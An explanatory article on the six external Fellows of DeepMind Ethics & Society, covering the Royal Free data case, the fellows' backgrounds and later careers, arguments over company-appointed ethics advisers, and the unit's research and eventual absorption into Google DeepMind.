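# The external Fellows of DeepMind Ethics & Society

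## Who the fellows were and what they were asked to do

DeepMind Ethics & Society was a research unit that the London artificial intelligence company DeepMind opened on 3 October 2017 to study the effects of AI on society. Six people from outside the company agreed to advise the unit as Fellows: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Diane Coyle, the computer scientist Edward Felten, the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey, and the development economist Jeffrey Sachs.

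Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and by 2017 the two were sister companies under the parent company Alphabet. The public knew DeepMind mainly for AlphaGo, a program that had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. AFP's *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) described the ethics unit's launch as the latest attempt by technology companies to calm fears that AI would escape human control. DeepMind also had a more ordinary problem involving hospital records.

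### The Royal Free case

On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that manages a London hospital, signed an agreement with a Google affiliate for DeepMind to process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply* (2017). DeepMind and the hospital's clinicians were building Streams, a phone app that checks test results for signs of acute kidney injury and alerts the right doctor or nurse. They used the records to test whether the app was safe.

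Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated for a year and ruled on 3 July 2017 that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act (*Royal Free*, 2017). The hospital had not adequately told patients about the test, and they would not reasonably have expected anyone to use their records in this way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), a law firm's note on the ruling, reported breaches of at least four of the Act's eight principles for handling personal data. The regulator could fine organisations up to £500,000, but instead it asked the hospital to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would keep patients' confidence in future trials, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit.

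The hospital was legally at fault. DeepMind had acted as a "data processor", a party that handles data on someone else's instructions. Still, in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017), DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and his colleague Dominic King admitted that the company had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data. They wrote that they had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and had neglected accountability to patients and the public. They also called it a mistake not to have publicised the project when it began. The problems were a thin contract, uninformed patients and a lack of publicity. AI had little to do with them, since Streams was at that stage only "designed to be ready" for AI-powered alerts.

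### The launch

DeepMind launched the unit three months after the regulator's ruling but had been preparing it for 18 months, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017). Preparation therefore began in the spring of 2016, more than a year before the ruling. The press first criticised the Royal Free deal at roughly the same time, so the controversy may have shaped the unit from early on. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) expected the announcement to go some way towards repairing DeepMind's public image. The launch post does not mention the hospital.

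The unit's two leaders, Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, both came from policy work. Harding had advised Nick Clegg, Britain's former deputy prime minister, and had led public policy for Google's European business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). Legassick was a technology consultant who had been a policy adviser at DeepMind. In their post *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) gave the unit two aims: to make ethics usable for the people who build technology, and to help society anticipate AI's effects and direct them for everyone's benefit. They held that AI should stay under meaningful human control and serve socially beneficial purposes, and they wanted research into what that would require in practice. The unit would do some of this research itself and pay outsiders for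 the rest, drawing on the humanities, the social sciences and civil society.

Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported that DeepMind Ethics & Society began with eight full-time researchers, six fellows and partnerships with nine research institutions, and planned to grow to 25 full-time employees within a year. The unit planned to start publishing in 2018. The fellows were unpaid, according to Futurism's *A World Leader in AI Just Established an Ethics Committee*.

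### The six fellows

Press summaries of who the fellows were contain several mistakes. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017), as the University of Manchester's press listing summarises it, wrongly described Bostrom as "a renowned physicist" and all six fellows as academics.

**Nick Bostrom** had been a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty since 2008 and director of the university's Future of Humanity Institute since 2005, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He had studied physics alongside philosophy. The list of his best-known work given by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy begins with the concept of existential risk, meaning a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) had introduced a wide readership to the possible dangers of machines far more intelligent than people.

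**Diane Coyle** was Professor of Economics at the University of Manchester. She had perhaps the most experience of the six in overseeing large organisations. *Diane Coyle full CV* (Coyle, 2024) lists eight years on the Competition Commission, a British regulator that could block mergers, and nine as a BBC trustee, including some months as acting chair. She also worked on the digital economy, and in May 2017 published an article on precarious work in it.

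**Edward Felten** taught computer science and public affairs at Princeton and did research on computer security and privacy. He had returned to the university at the start of 2017 from the White House, where he was deputy chief technology officer under President Obama. Earlier, he had been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

**Christiana Figueres** was known for running the secretariat of the UN climate convention from 2010 to 2016, a period that included the negotiation of the Paris Agreement. IFLScience's *DeepMind creates ethics and society unit* correctly called her the UN's former climate chief. In 2017 she was leading Mission 2020, a campaign to get global emissions falling by 2020. She had no record in AI, but she had experience getting nearly 200 governments to agree on a text.

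**James Manyika** was a senior partner at McKinsey and chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economic research arm, as Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) noted. The institute had published a large study of automation and employment in January 2017. McKinsey was also linked to DeepMind through the Partnership on AI, which DeepMind had helped found and McKinsey had joined in May 2017.

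**Jeffrey Sachs** was a Columbia University economist known for his work on poverty and sustainable development. He was still advising the UN Secretary-General on the UN's development goals, though Futurism called him a former UN adviser. He had given up his post as director of Columbia's Earth Institute in 2016, but Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind launches AI ethics research unit* described him as its director.

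Three of the six came from economics or development, and the others were a philosopher, a computer scientist with government experience and a diplomat. Legassick and Harding valued the group for its "diversity of thought", and on some questions it had that, because someone who worries about human extinction and someone who measures productivity will not often propose the same research. But the group had no practising lawyer, doctor, nurse, trade unionist or civil rights campaigner. It also had nobody who spoke for patients, although patient data had caused DeepMind's most public failure. The launch post praised Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms and the work of Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo on the social consequences of AI, but none of the fellows was known mainly for research of that kind.

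### What the unit meant to study

The unit organized its work into six broad themes, five of which International Business Times listed at the launch.

- *Privacy, transparency and fairness.* Can a program that never sees a defendant's race still treat Black and white defendants differently? It can, as Science Trends explained, if it relies on facts that go along with race, such as the quality of housing in an area.
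- *Economic impact.* Who loses income when software takes over a task, and who collects the gains?
- *Governance and accountability.* When a hospital hands records to a company that acts on its instructions, which of them answers to the patients?
- *Managing AI risk.* How could governments limit weapons that choose their own targets? Suleyman had signed an open letter to the UN on this subject earlier that year.
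- *AI morality and values.* What should a driverless car do when it cannot avoid a collision? SiliconANGLE pointed out that Waymo, another Alphabet company, would need an answer.
- *AI and the world's complex challenges.* Where could machine learning do most to cut emissions, and who should decide that this is what it is for?

The fellows match this list rather well. Felten fit under privacy, Coyle and Manyika under economic impact, Bostrom under risk, and Figueres and Sachs under the world's complex challenges. DeepMind may have recruited fellows to match an existing list, or the fellows may have helped to draw it up, and the launch post is consistent with either.

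There is more evidence of the fellows' work on the five principles. Legassick and Harding wrote that DeepMind had developed them with the fellows, other academics and civil society. The principles were public by the day of the launch, so at least some of the fellows must have started work before then. There is no record of who contributed what.

*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (Otjacques, 2019) reproduces the headings of the unit's five principles: social benefit; rigorous and evidence-based; transparent and open; diverse and interdisciplinary; collaborative and inclusive. The headings don't commit anybody to very much, but Science Trends' longer summary gives more specific commitments. Under the second principle, the unit would open its research to peer review and criticism. Under the third, it would say whom it was working with and on what, and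 its grants would be unrestricted, so it would not try to influence the results of studies it paid for. Researchers who worked with the unit would disclose any money they had received from it. These are real safeguards of the sort that universities look for in industry funding, and an outsider could in principle catch the unit breaking them.

These safeguards apply to research, however. Otjacques took the five principles to govern DeepMind's work on AI in general, and the first does concern the technology itself, which people should develop for the good of society and the environment. But it includes no test or procedure. The precise promises all apply to studies that the unit would carry out or fund, so they would not have covered a hospital app like Streams.

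### The stated role

DeepMind's description of the fellows' role shows the same limit. It wanted them to help provide "oversight, critical feedback and guidance for our research strategy and work program". The fullest surviving version of this description is in *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, a blog post from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics institute. The institute's website now dates the post to August 2023, but the text was clearly written in the days after the launch.

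The fellows were given "oversight" of a research strategy and a work programme, which in context means those of the unit rather than the company. This covered which questions the unit took up, whom it funded, and perhaps how well it did the work. Reporters disagreed about how far the unit's remit reached. SiliconANGLE expected it to write ethical guidelines for DeepMind and thought that an in-house team could steer the company away from misusing its technology. Quartz saw no indication that the group would examine DeepMind's own work, and DeepMind's wording supports that reading. A fellow could have proposed a study of consent in hospital trials, but nothing in the stated role entitled a fellow to read DeepMind's contracts with hospitals.

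The launch post is even vaguer. Legassick and Harding thanked the fellows for their "advice and guidance" and called them "a respected group of independent thinkers". They did not say how long the fellows would serve or how often they would meet. They also did not mention any access to DeepMind's projects or staff, any duty or right to publish the fellows' conclusions, or any power to delay or stop a piece of work.

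Letters of appointment could have covered all of this, so its absence from the launch post is weak evidence about what DeepMind and the fellows had privately agreed. But the omission meant that nobody outside could have told in October 2017 whether the fellows were doing the job well, or at all. DeepMind had been more specific about the nine outside reviewers of its health business. Suleyman and King had written in July 2017 that those reviewers would soon publish the findings from their first year. Science Trends wrongly assigned that panel to the new unit, but the two were separate. DeepMind did name its fellows, which it had refused to do for the members of the AI ethics board that Google had reportedly agreed to set up when it bought the company.

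## The case for and against ethics advisers chosen by the company

DeepMind's fellows were an example of a company ethics body, meaning any board, panel or group of advisers that a company sets up to consider the ethics of its own work. People already disagreed about the value of such bodies when DeepMind named its six fellows, and scholars have argued about it much more since.

### The case for

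Legassick and Harding wrote that technology is "not value neutral", so the people who make it must answer for its effects on society and build in protections from the start. On this view, a laboratory that left ethics to regulators and universities would be neglecting part of its own job. That is a good reason for a company to pay for ethics work, but it does not settle who should choose the people who do it.

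The fellows do not appear to have published their reasons for taking the role. Felten came closest a year after the launch, when Axios' *AI makers get political* (2018) quoted him on the public duties of AI researchers. He thought it "only fair" that people whose lives AI will change should have some say in how that happens. But he was talking about the public, which six advisers cannot speak for.

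Outsiders also know things that a laboratory's staff do not. Machine learning researchers can easily overlook what a hospital owes its patients, as DeepMind did. Coyle had spent years judging companies as a regulator, and Figueres knew how governments reach agreement. Legassick and Harding hoped that the unit would challenge assumptions, "including our own".

Advisers inside a company may also be able to give advice sooner. A journal article can take a year to appear, and by then the engineers may have finished the product. The political philosopher Iason Gabriel has worked at DeepMind since 2017, where his job is to anticipate the ethical consequences of his colleagues' work, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. In 2026 the company hired the Cambridge academic Henry Shevlin to work on machine consciousness and people's relationships with AI, as Varsity's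 *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* reported. But both men are employees. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, expected boards of employees to get information more easily than outsiders and to understand the company better, so the argument about speed is weaker for a part-time fellow.

Outsiders do find it easier to be frank. Harvard Business Review's *The ethical dilemma at the heart of big tech companies* (2019) described how employees responsible for ethics face pressure to fit in, which makes it harder for them to object. A moral victory can look like a punishment when questionable products earn large bonuses, but a professor who advises unpaid has no bonus to lose. DeepMind combined staff researchers, who were close to the engineers, with fellows who had jobs elsewhere. This was sensible, provided the two groups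 talked often.

### Who picks the advisers and the questions

Advisers' independence from a company depends on who appoints them, who pays them, what they may see and what they may publish. Within days of the launch, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote that the unit would no doubt be an important source of knowledge but, being internal to DeepMind, would lack the independence "essential for building public confidence". The council was responding to techUK, a technology trade association, whose deputy chief executive had just proposed an independent body on data and AI modelled on the council. The council therefore had a stake in the comparison, and it expected a better structure to come from work involving the Nuffield Foundation, one of its funders.

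Quartz was more concerned about which questions the unit would study, and doubted that it would examine DeepMind's own work. It complained that large technology companies had spent a year advertising their commitment to ethics while producing little of value. For example, it said the Partnership on AI had done little since May 2017 except retweet its board members. An ethics unit could publish excellent research on biased software in courtrooms without ever challenging the company that owns it. As Green (2021) points out, almost nobody in technology disputes that it is desirable to be ethical, and the real dispute is over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it.

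The best reply is that somebody has to appoint the advisers, and a company can do it without keeping control of them. Schuett and colleagues described how Meta used a special committee to choose the first members of its Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, and let the public suggest later members. A company's choice of its own advisers also doesn't reveal its motive. In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found considerable variation in how firms use ethics. These are fair points, but DeepMind announced no safeguard like Meta's.

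### Advice without power

A company can easily take advice to add a paragraph on fairness. Sceptics expect it to ignore advice that would delay a product or end a contract, unless its advisers have the right to stop or change a project. In 2022 Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the 11 members resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount. The human rights organisation Access Now left the Partnership on AI because it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), a study of technology companies' funding of universities.

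Schuett and colleagues thought boards with binding power would probably be more effective, but the only one they could find was Meta's Oversight Board. They expected most companies to resist giving up so much control. Even a binding contract has limits, because a company can break it and accept the legal liability.

Defenders reply that advice can work without legal force. In *Ethics for AI*, a paper sceptical of new AI regulation, Williamson (2020) argued that a voluntary commitment can give employees a focal point for their conduct. A company that is consistent about privacy may guide its staff better than detailed terms and conditions do. Williamson conceded that voluntary commitments fail where everyone has to act together, as with greenhouse gases. Advisers can also publish their objections or resign, and employees can threaten to follow them. This pressure depends on the advisers hearing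 about a plan in time and being free to talk about it. Advisers can also influence a company quietly, but this leaves few traces, so outsiders find it hard to tell whether they had any effect.

### Reputation and regulation

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethics work to improve its reputation or delay regulation without changing what it does. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that companies and governments both treat ethics as the easy alternative to law. As one example, he described a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the unlawful sharing of the Royal Free's patient records. This is the behaviour that critics feared, but Wagner's account of one speaker does not establish the company's position.

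His other example was the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply enforce the rights. He proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethics scheme seriously:

- early and regular engagement with everyone who has a stake
- a mechanism for independent outside oversight
- transparent procedures for making decisions
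- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights
- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law, and of what happens when they conflict

Wagner judged that DeepMind had failed to address many of these. The unit could claim some credit for consulting academics and civil society and for publishing its principles. But in its launch post, the unit did not explain how those principles relate to the law, which was the main lesson of the Royal Free case.

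Famous advisers make the problem worse if the public gives a company credit for their reputations before they have done anything. The New York Post called the fellows "esteemed academics" within three days of the launch. Abdalla and Abdalla found a precedent in the American tobacco industry, whose research council had distinguished scientists as advisers and funded a good deal of sound research, most of it unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Jurors at a 1990 product liability trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

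The best reply is Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She accepted that ethics washing was growing but thought that its critics had started to dismiss moral philosophy itself as merely a public relations tool, a rival to political organising or an academic pastime, which she called "ethics bashing". In her view, moral philosophy is a way of evaluating competing policies and does not commit anyone to self-regulation. A fellow could therefore use it to argue for stricter law. Wagner's charge of delay also needs more evidence, since he did not identify any law that DeepMind's unit had held up.

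### Company money and academic research

Silicon Republic reported further questions from Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch. She asked how DeepMind would keep its research impartial when it was paying to study the ethics of a technology from which it hoped to profit. She also asked who was funding the unit, and wanted DeepMind either to name the members of its AI ethics board or to explain why it had not. In its principles, the unit promised unrestricted grants and disclosure, which partly answered her questions.

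In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain that unrestricted grants may not be enough because of what they call "industrial selection". A company can fund scientists whose views already suit it and then leave them alone. The money helps those scientists publish and win promotion, and their approach spreads through the field although nobody has behaved dishonestly.

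Choices of method matter as well. Meta's researchers used a lenient test of statistical significance (p < 0.1) when they measured Facebook's benefits for well-being. A research collaboration on the 2020 US election applied a stricter test to possible harms. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but a correction for multiple comparisons raised it to 0.076, so the researchers treated the result as not significant. Under the lenient test, it would have been significant even after the correction. Each choice is defensible on its own, so peer reviewers may not object to either.

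Abdalla and Abdalla tried to measure how widespread the funding is. They searched public information for ties between 14 large technology companies and the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They counted grants and awards to the professor, funding during graduate or postdoctoral work, and any employment, including internships. The percentages below exclude professors whose funding they could not establish.

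| Group | Direct funding from the companies | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Professors with at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness, January 2015 to April 2020 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify 16 of the 49 ethics researchers, so the true share with direct company funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The figures also give no indication that companies single out ethicists. Among professors working on any kind of AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money. That is 58%, the same share as among the ethics researchers with known funding.

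More importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla's study cannot show that funding influenced professors, because it did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. It also counts an old internship as a tie, and all four universities it covers are elite institutions, where funding tends to concentrate. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they cannot prove intent either. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the release of internal documents, and no comparable litigation had exposed the technology companies' dealings with academics.

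Counting papers instead of people gives much smaller numbers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) uses the funding acknowledged in papers at ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. But 12% of the company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Acknowledgements understate funding, and citations measure attention rather than bias. Still, most AI research at these conferences did not depend on direct company grants.

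Defenders of company funding can argue that it gives researchers access to company systems. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, though they would rather have the law compel companies to provide it. They also think disclosure of funding is too weak a remedy and want researchers who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies. Disclosure also depends on researchers reporting their ties, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of an article on AI policy in which five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies.

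All this applies more to the unit's grant holders than to the fellows, who took no fee. But an unpaid adviser's university may still receive company money.

### The design questions applied to the fellows

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five questions, without recommending any one design. Their focus was on reducing large-scale risks, so the questions are a demanding test for six people advising a research unit, but they still help identify what DeepMind left unsaid.

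Schuett and colleagues list six responsibilities an ethics board could have: advising the company's directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethics principles and protecting whistleblowers. The fellows' stated role, giving guidance on the unit's research, is not on the list. The closest is interpreting ethics principles, since the fellows had helped develop the unit's. It is not known whether they had any channel to DeepMind's directors.

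An ethics board can be a separate legal entity with a contract or part of the company, like the panel Microsoft set up in July 2017. The fellows were outsiders attached to an internal unit. DeepMind could presumably have ended their role by closing the unit, whereas a separate entity might have survived. The terms of any contract are unknown.

DeepMind chose six fellows, while most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues surveyed had between ten and 20 members. A conflict of interest matters more in a small group. Schuett and colleagues expected most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and the fellows had little legal expertise. They were senior, which helps advisers who cannot give orders to be heard. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. DeepMind paid its fellows nothing, which Schuett and colleagues consider reasonable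 only for light or part-time work. The fellows' hours, their length of service and the grounds for removing them are unknown.

The fellows' stated role gave them no power to bind the company. It is unknown whether they voted, how often they met or whether anyone kept minutes. Other companies disclosed more about their advisers. Axon's ethics board met officially twice a year and published two annual reports, and Google planned four meetings a year for its 2019 advisory council.

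*What resources does it have?* Meta pays the Oversight Board's $20 million annual budget into a trust several years ahead, so that it cannot easily use the money as leverage. No budget for the fellows is on record. The unit's researchers could have supported them, but it is unknown whether they did, or what access the fellows had to internal documents. That access probably mattered more than money. Outside advisers depend on what a company chooses to show them, and the company may leave out the awkward parts or bury them in long documents. A fellow who saw only the unit's research plans would have had no way to notice another data-sharing deal like the one with the Royal Free.

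### Where the two sides part

A defender of the fellows can accept that DeepMind chose them, that they had no veto and that their names helped the company, and still believe that a well-timed objection changes what engineers build. A critic believes this happens only when the change requires little sacrifice from the company. The most useful evidence would be a project that DeepMind delayed or dropped, to its own disadvantage, after a fellow objected.

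Critics and defenders also disagree about whether independence lasts. People with secure posts elsewhere may start out independent, but over the years they get to know the staff and may come to value the company's invitations. Abdalla and Abdalla think that repeated friendly contact can shift a scholar's views without anyone intending it. Defenders answer that advisers who keep their distance know too little to be useful. Manyika's tie became much closer when he later went to work for Google.

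## What the unit did and what became of the fellows

The unit's first public project was a lecture series with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. On 4 October 2017, within a day of the unit's launch, the academy announced that it and DeepMind would hold public lectures in 2018 on AI research and its implications for society. The academy already had a policy programme on machine learning. In a report earlier that year, it had called for "careful stewardship" of the technology and an informed public debate about what people want it to do and who benefits (Royal Society, 2017).

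At least two of the speakers were known as critics of large technology companies. Kate Crawford, whose research the launch post had praised, lectured on the politics of AI, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz lectured on the future of work. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork spoke about fairness in algorithms. DeepMind deserves credit for helping to give such speakers a platform, although a public lecture does not require the company's engineers to do anything.

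DeepMind described the rest of the unit's public work on an undated web page, *Safety and Ethics*. The unit supported citizens' juries on AI ethics held by the RSA, a British charity concerned with social policy. A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence from experts, discuss it at length and make recommendations. The jurors considered when it is appropriate for automated systems to make decisions about people, which falls under the unit's theme of governance and accountability.

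DeepMind also gave unrestricted grants to "several universities", but the page does not name them or give the sums. The unit had promised to say whom it was working with and on what, so it may have published the list elsewhere. Its academic partners at launch included the AI Now Institute at New York University and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as The Verge reported in *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017).

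### The research papers

DeepMind's ethics researchers published in ordinary academic form, and three of their papers give a fair idea of the range.

William Isaac belonged to DeepMind's "Ethics and Society Team", according to the Social Science Research Council's *William Isaac*. With his colleague Silvia Chiappa he wrote *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2018), which revisits the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Chiappa and Isaac drew the data as a diagram of causes and effects, and called a dataset unfair if a sensitive attribute such as race influences the outcome along a path that people consider unfair. The same statistical gap between two groups can be acceptable or not, depending on the path that produces it. Judging such a program therefore requires asking how the unfairness got into the data,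 as well as looking at error rates.

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) belongs under morality and values. Gabriel asked what an AI system should be aligned with, and distinguished between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can all conflict. A system that follows instructions to the letter may defeat the intention behind them, and a system that satisfies people's preferences may harm their interests. He looked for fair principles that people with different beliefs could all endorse. He did not think engineers should look for the one true moral theory, because people disagree too deeply about morality and a group that imposed its own answer would be dominating the others. He considered three ways to find fair principles: existing agreement on human rights, choice behind a "veil of ignorance" by people who do not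 know their position in society, and voting or other methods of combining views.

In *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues set out 21 risks of programs that generate text. The risks include discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, users trusting a chatbot too much, and damage to jobs and the environment. DeepMind released the paper together with Gopher, its large language model. Quartz had doubted in 2017 that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work, but here the ethics staff were at least writing about a technology their colleagues were building. According to DeepMind's page, the ethicists also work closely with its AI researchers to find ways of reducing risk. But the paper is a survey of possible harms and does not report whether anyone at DeepMind changed or delayed anything because of them.

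These projects cover fairness, governance, risk and values quite well. Economic impact got only Stiglitz's lecture and part of Weidinger's survey, which is little for a theme on which two of the six fellows were experts. The last theme, AI and the world's complex challenges, got the least attention. None of the projects was about where machine learning could do most to cut emissions or reduce poverty. DeepMind's engineers worked on saving energy in Google's data centres, but that was a technical project outside the unit. If these projects are representative, Figueres and Sachs had the least to advise on.

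### Traces of the fellows' advice

The best evidence about the fellows' terms is a 2017 WIRED article, *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*. The fellows had not signed any non-disclosure agreements, and Coyle told the magazine that she could say what she liked "about anything, anywhere". The fellows therefore did well on one of the four tests of independence, what advisers may publish.

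Less encouragingly, the lack of a confidentiality agreement also suggests that DeepMind did not plan to show the fellows anything very secret. Companies normally ask outsiders to sign one before showing them unreleased products or contracts. DeepMind may instead have trusted six eminent people to be discreet, but limited access would fit the fellows' stated role.

Legassick and Harding credited the fellows with helping to develop the unit's principles, the only work in which their part is documented. Other evidence of their involvement is weak. DeepMind released a podcast episode on the ethics of AI in September 2019, and the reading list for DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) includes a research agenda on AI governance from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute was a leading centre for the subject, so DeepMind would probably have recommended the agenda anyway. DeepMind's description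 of the unit's work on its website mentioned the Royal Society, the RSA and the universities but not the fellows. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's biography of Coyle, *Diane Coyle*, lists the Office for National Statistics and the National Infrastructure Commission but omits DeepMind.

These omissions don't show that the fellows were idle, because a short biography leaves out most of what a person has done. An adviser could have spent hours on the telephone with Harding without a biography mentioning it. But there is no evidence here that the fellows were active either. It is unclear what they advised after October 2017, whether anyone took the advice, and when their appointments ended. Minutes or the acknowledgements in research papers could provide that evidence.

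### From a unit to internal committees

The unit also has no clear end date. Harding was still its co-lead on 3 September 2019, when she appeared on the podcast with Isaac, Chiappa and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. Suleyman, the co-founder who had spoken most for the company on ethics, had gone on leave the month before. In December 2019 he announced a move to Google, which he left in early 2022. Legassick stayed in the work longer than is obvious from the unit's publicity, co-authoring Weidinger's survey in December 2021.

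The larger change came in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told employees that the changes would help them build more capable AI "safely and responsibly". The new laboratory had to deliver products, above all the Gemini models. WIRED reported in early 2024, in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, that an internal committee, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, was responsible for reviewing Gemini's ethics.

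Unlike the fellows, the council reviewed the company's own models, but its members were employees. DeepMind had started its ethics unit in 2017 with both employees and outsiders, and by 2024 employees did the formal reviewing.

Google then brought more of this work into the laboratory in April 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It moved other responsibility teams to a central Trust and Safety group. The reason for the first move is sensible, but it became awkward for Google two years later.

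### Where the fellows went

Of the fellows' later careers, Manyika's matters most for the argument about independence. He was still a senior partner at McKinsey in 2021, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Introducing our Research Associates nominated in 2021*. In 2022 he joined Google as a senior vice president for technology and society. By 2026 he was president for research, labs, technology and society, the title given in a published interview with DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*).

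Taking the job does not by itself discredit his advice in 2017, because he took it more than four years later and nothing suggests that anyone had it in mind at the launch. The general difficulty is that a company may want to hire its unpaid senior advisers, and both sides know it. A rule against hiring former advisers for some years would remove the doubt, but DeepMind announced no such rule.

Coyle is the best example on the other side. She left Manchester in March 2018 to become the first Bennett Professor of Public Policy at Cambridge, where she co-directed the Bennett Institute. In 2019 she and four other experts advised the British government, in *Unlocking Digital Competition*, to create a new regulatory unit and a code of conduct for the most powerful digital platforms. They plainly had Google in mind, among others. She may or may not still have been a fellow by then, but her connection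 with DeepMind had not stopped her from recommending tougher regulation of its sister company. She also joined the advisory board of the Minderoo Centre, which wants to "radically rethink the power relationships between technology, society and our planet".

Her institute later brought in Harding, DeepMind's former head of ethics, who directed its AI and Geopolitics Project after leaving the company. There is no sign that DeepMind gained anything from the move.

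The other four did not go to Google. Bostrom was still leading the Future of Humanity Institute in January 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute's *BAGI bios* (2019), and led it until Oxford closed it in April 2024. Felten joined the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog on government surveillance, in 2018. President Trump dismissed him in January 2025. Figueres kept campaigning on climate change and co-wrote *The Future We Choose* (2020). Sachs stayed at Columbia, where he directs the Center for Sustainable Development.

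### Weapons and the Pentagon

DeepMind said on its *Safety and Ethics* page that a responsible approach means ruling out some uses of AI altogether, and gave as an example the public pledges it had signed against using its technology for lethal autonomous weapons. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles with a broader list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

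On 4 February 2025, Manyika and Hassabis announced a new version of the principles without that list. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was a global competition to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. They said Google would still weigh benefits against risks and keep to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

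There is a serious case for this view, and many people outside Google hold it. But Google replaced a promise not to build weapons, which outsiders could check, with a promise to weigh benefits against risks, which leaves the judgment to the company. Critics of voluntary ethics had warned about this sort of retreat. One of the two people who announced the change had been an outside ethics adviser to DeepMind, though he was writing as a Google executive, and there is no sign that the unit or its other fellows had any say.

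In April 2026 Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the use of its AI. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who tried to prevent it, gives his account in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He argued his case over lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists. Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rival company in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Turner also sought help from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at a conference on safe and ethical AI, and was disappointed. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. Turner proposed his own framework, but it was not evaluated, and Google then signed the agreement quietly.

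*Why I Left Google DeepMind* is one participant's account, and an angry one. In it, Turner describes approaching executives one at a time and looking for outside allies on his own initiative. A standing group of outsiders with access to the contract and a right to be heard would have been an obvious place to go, but the fellows of 2017 had never been such a group.

Turner adds that Hassabis afterwards insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". This is hard to reconcile with the post Hassabis co-wrote in 2025, unless he meant they had not changed since then.

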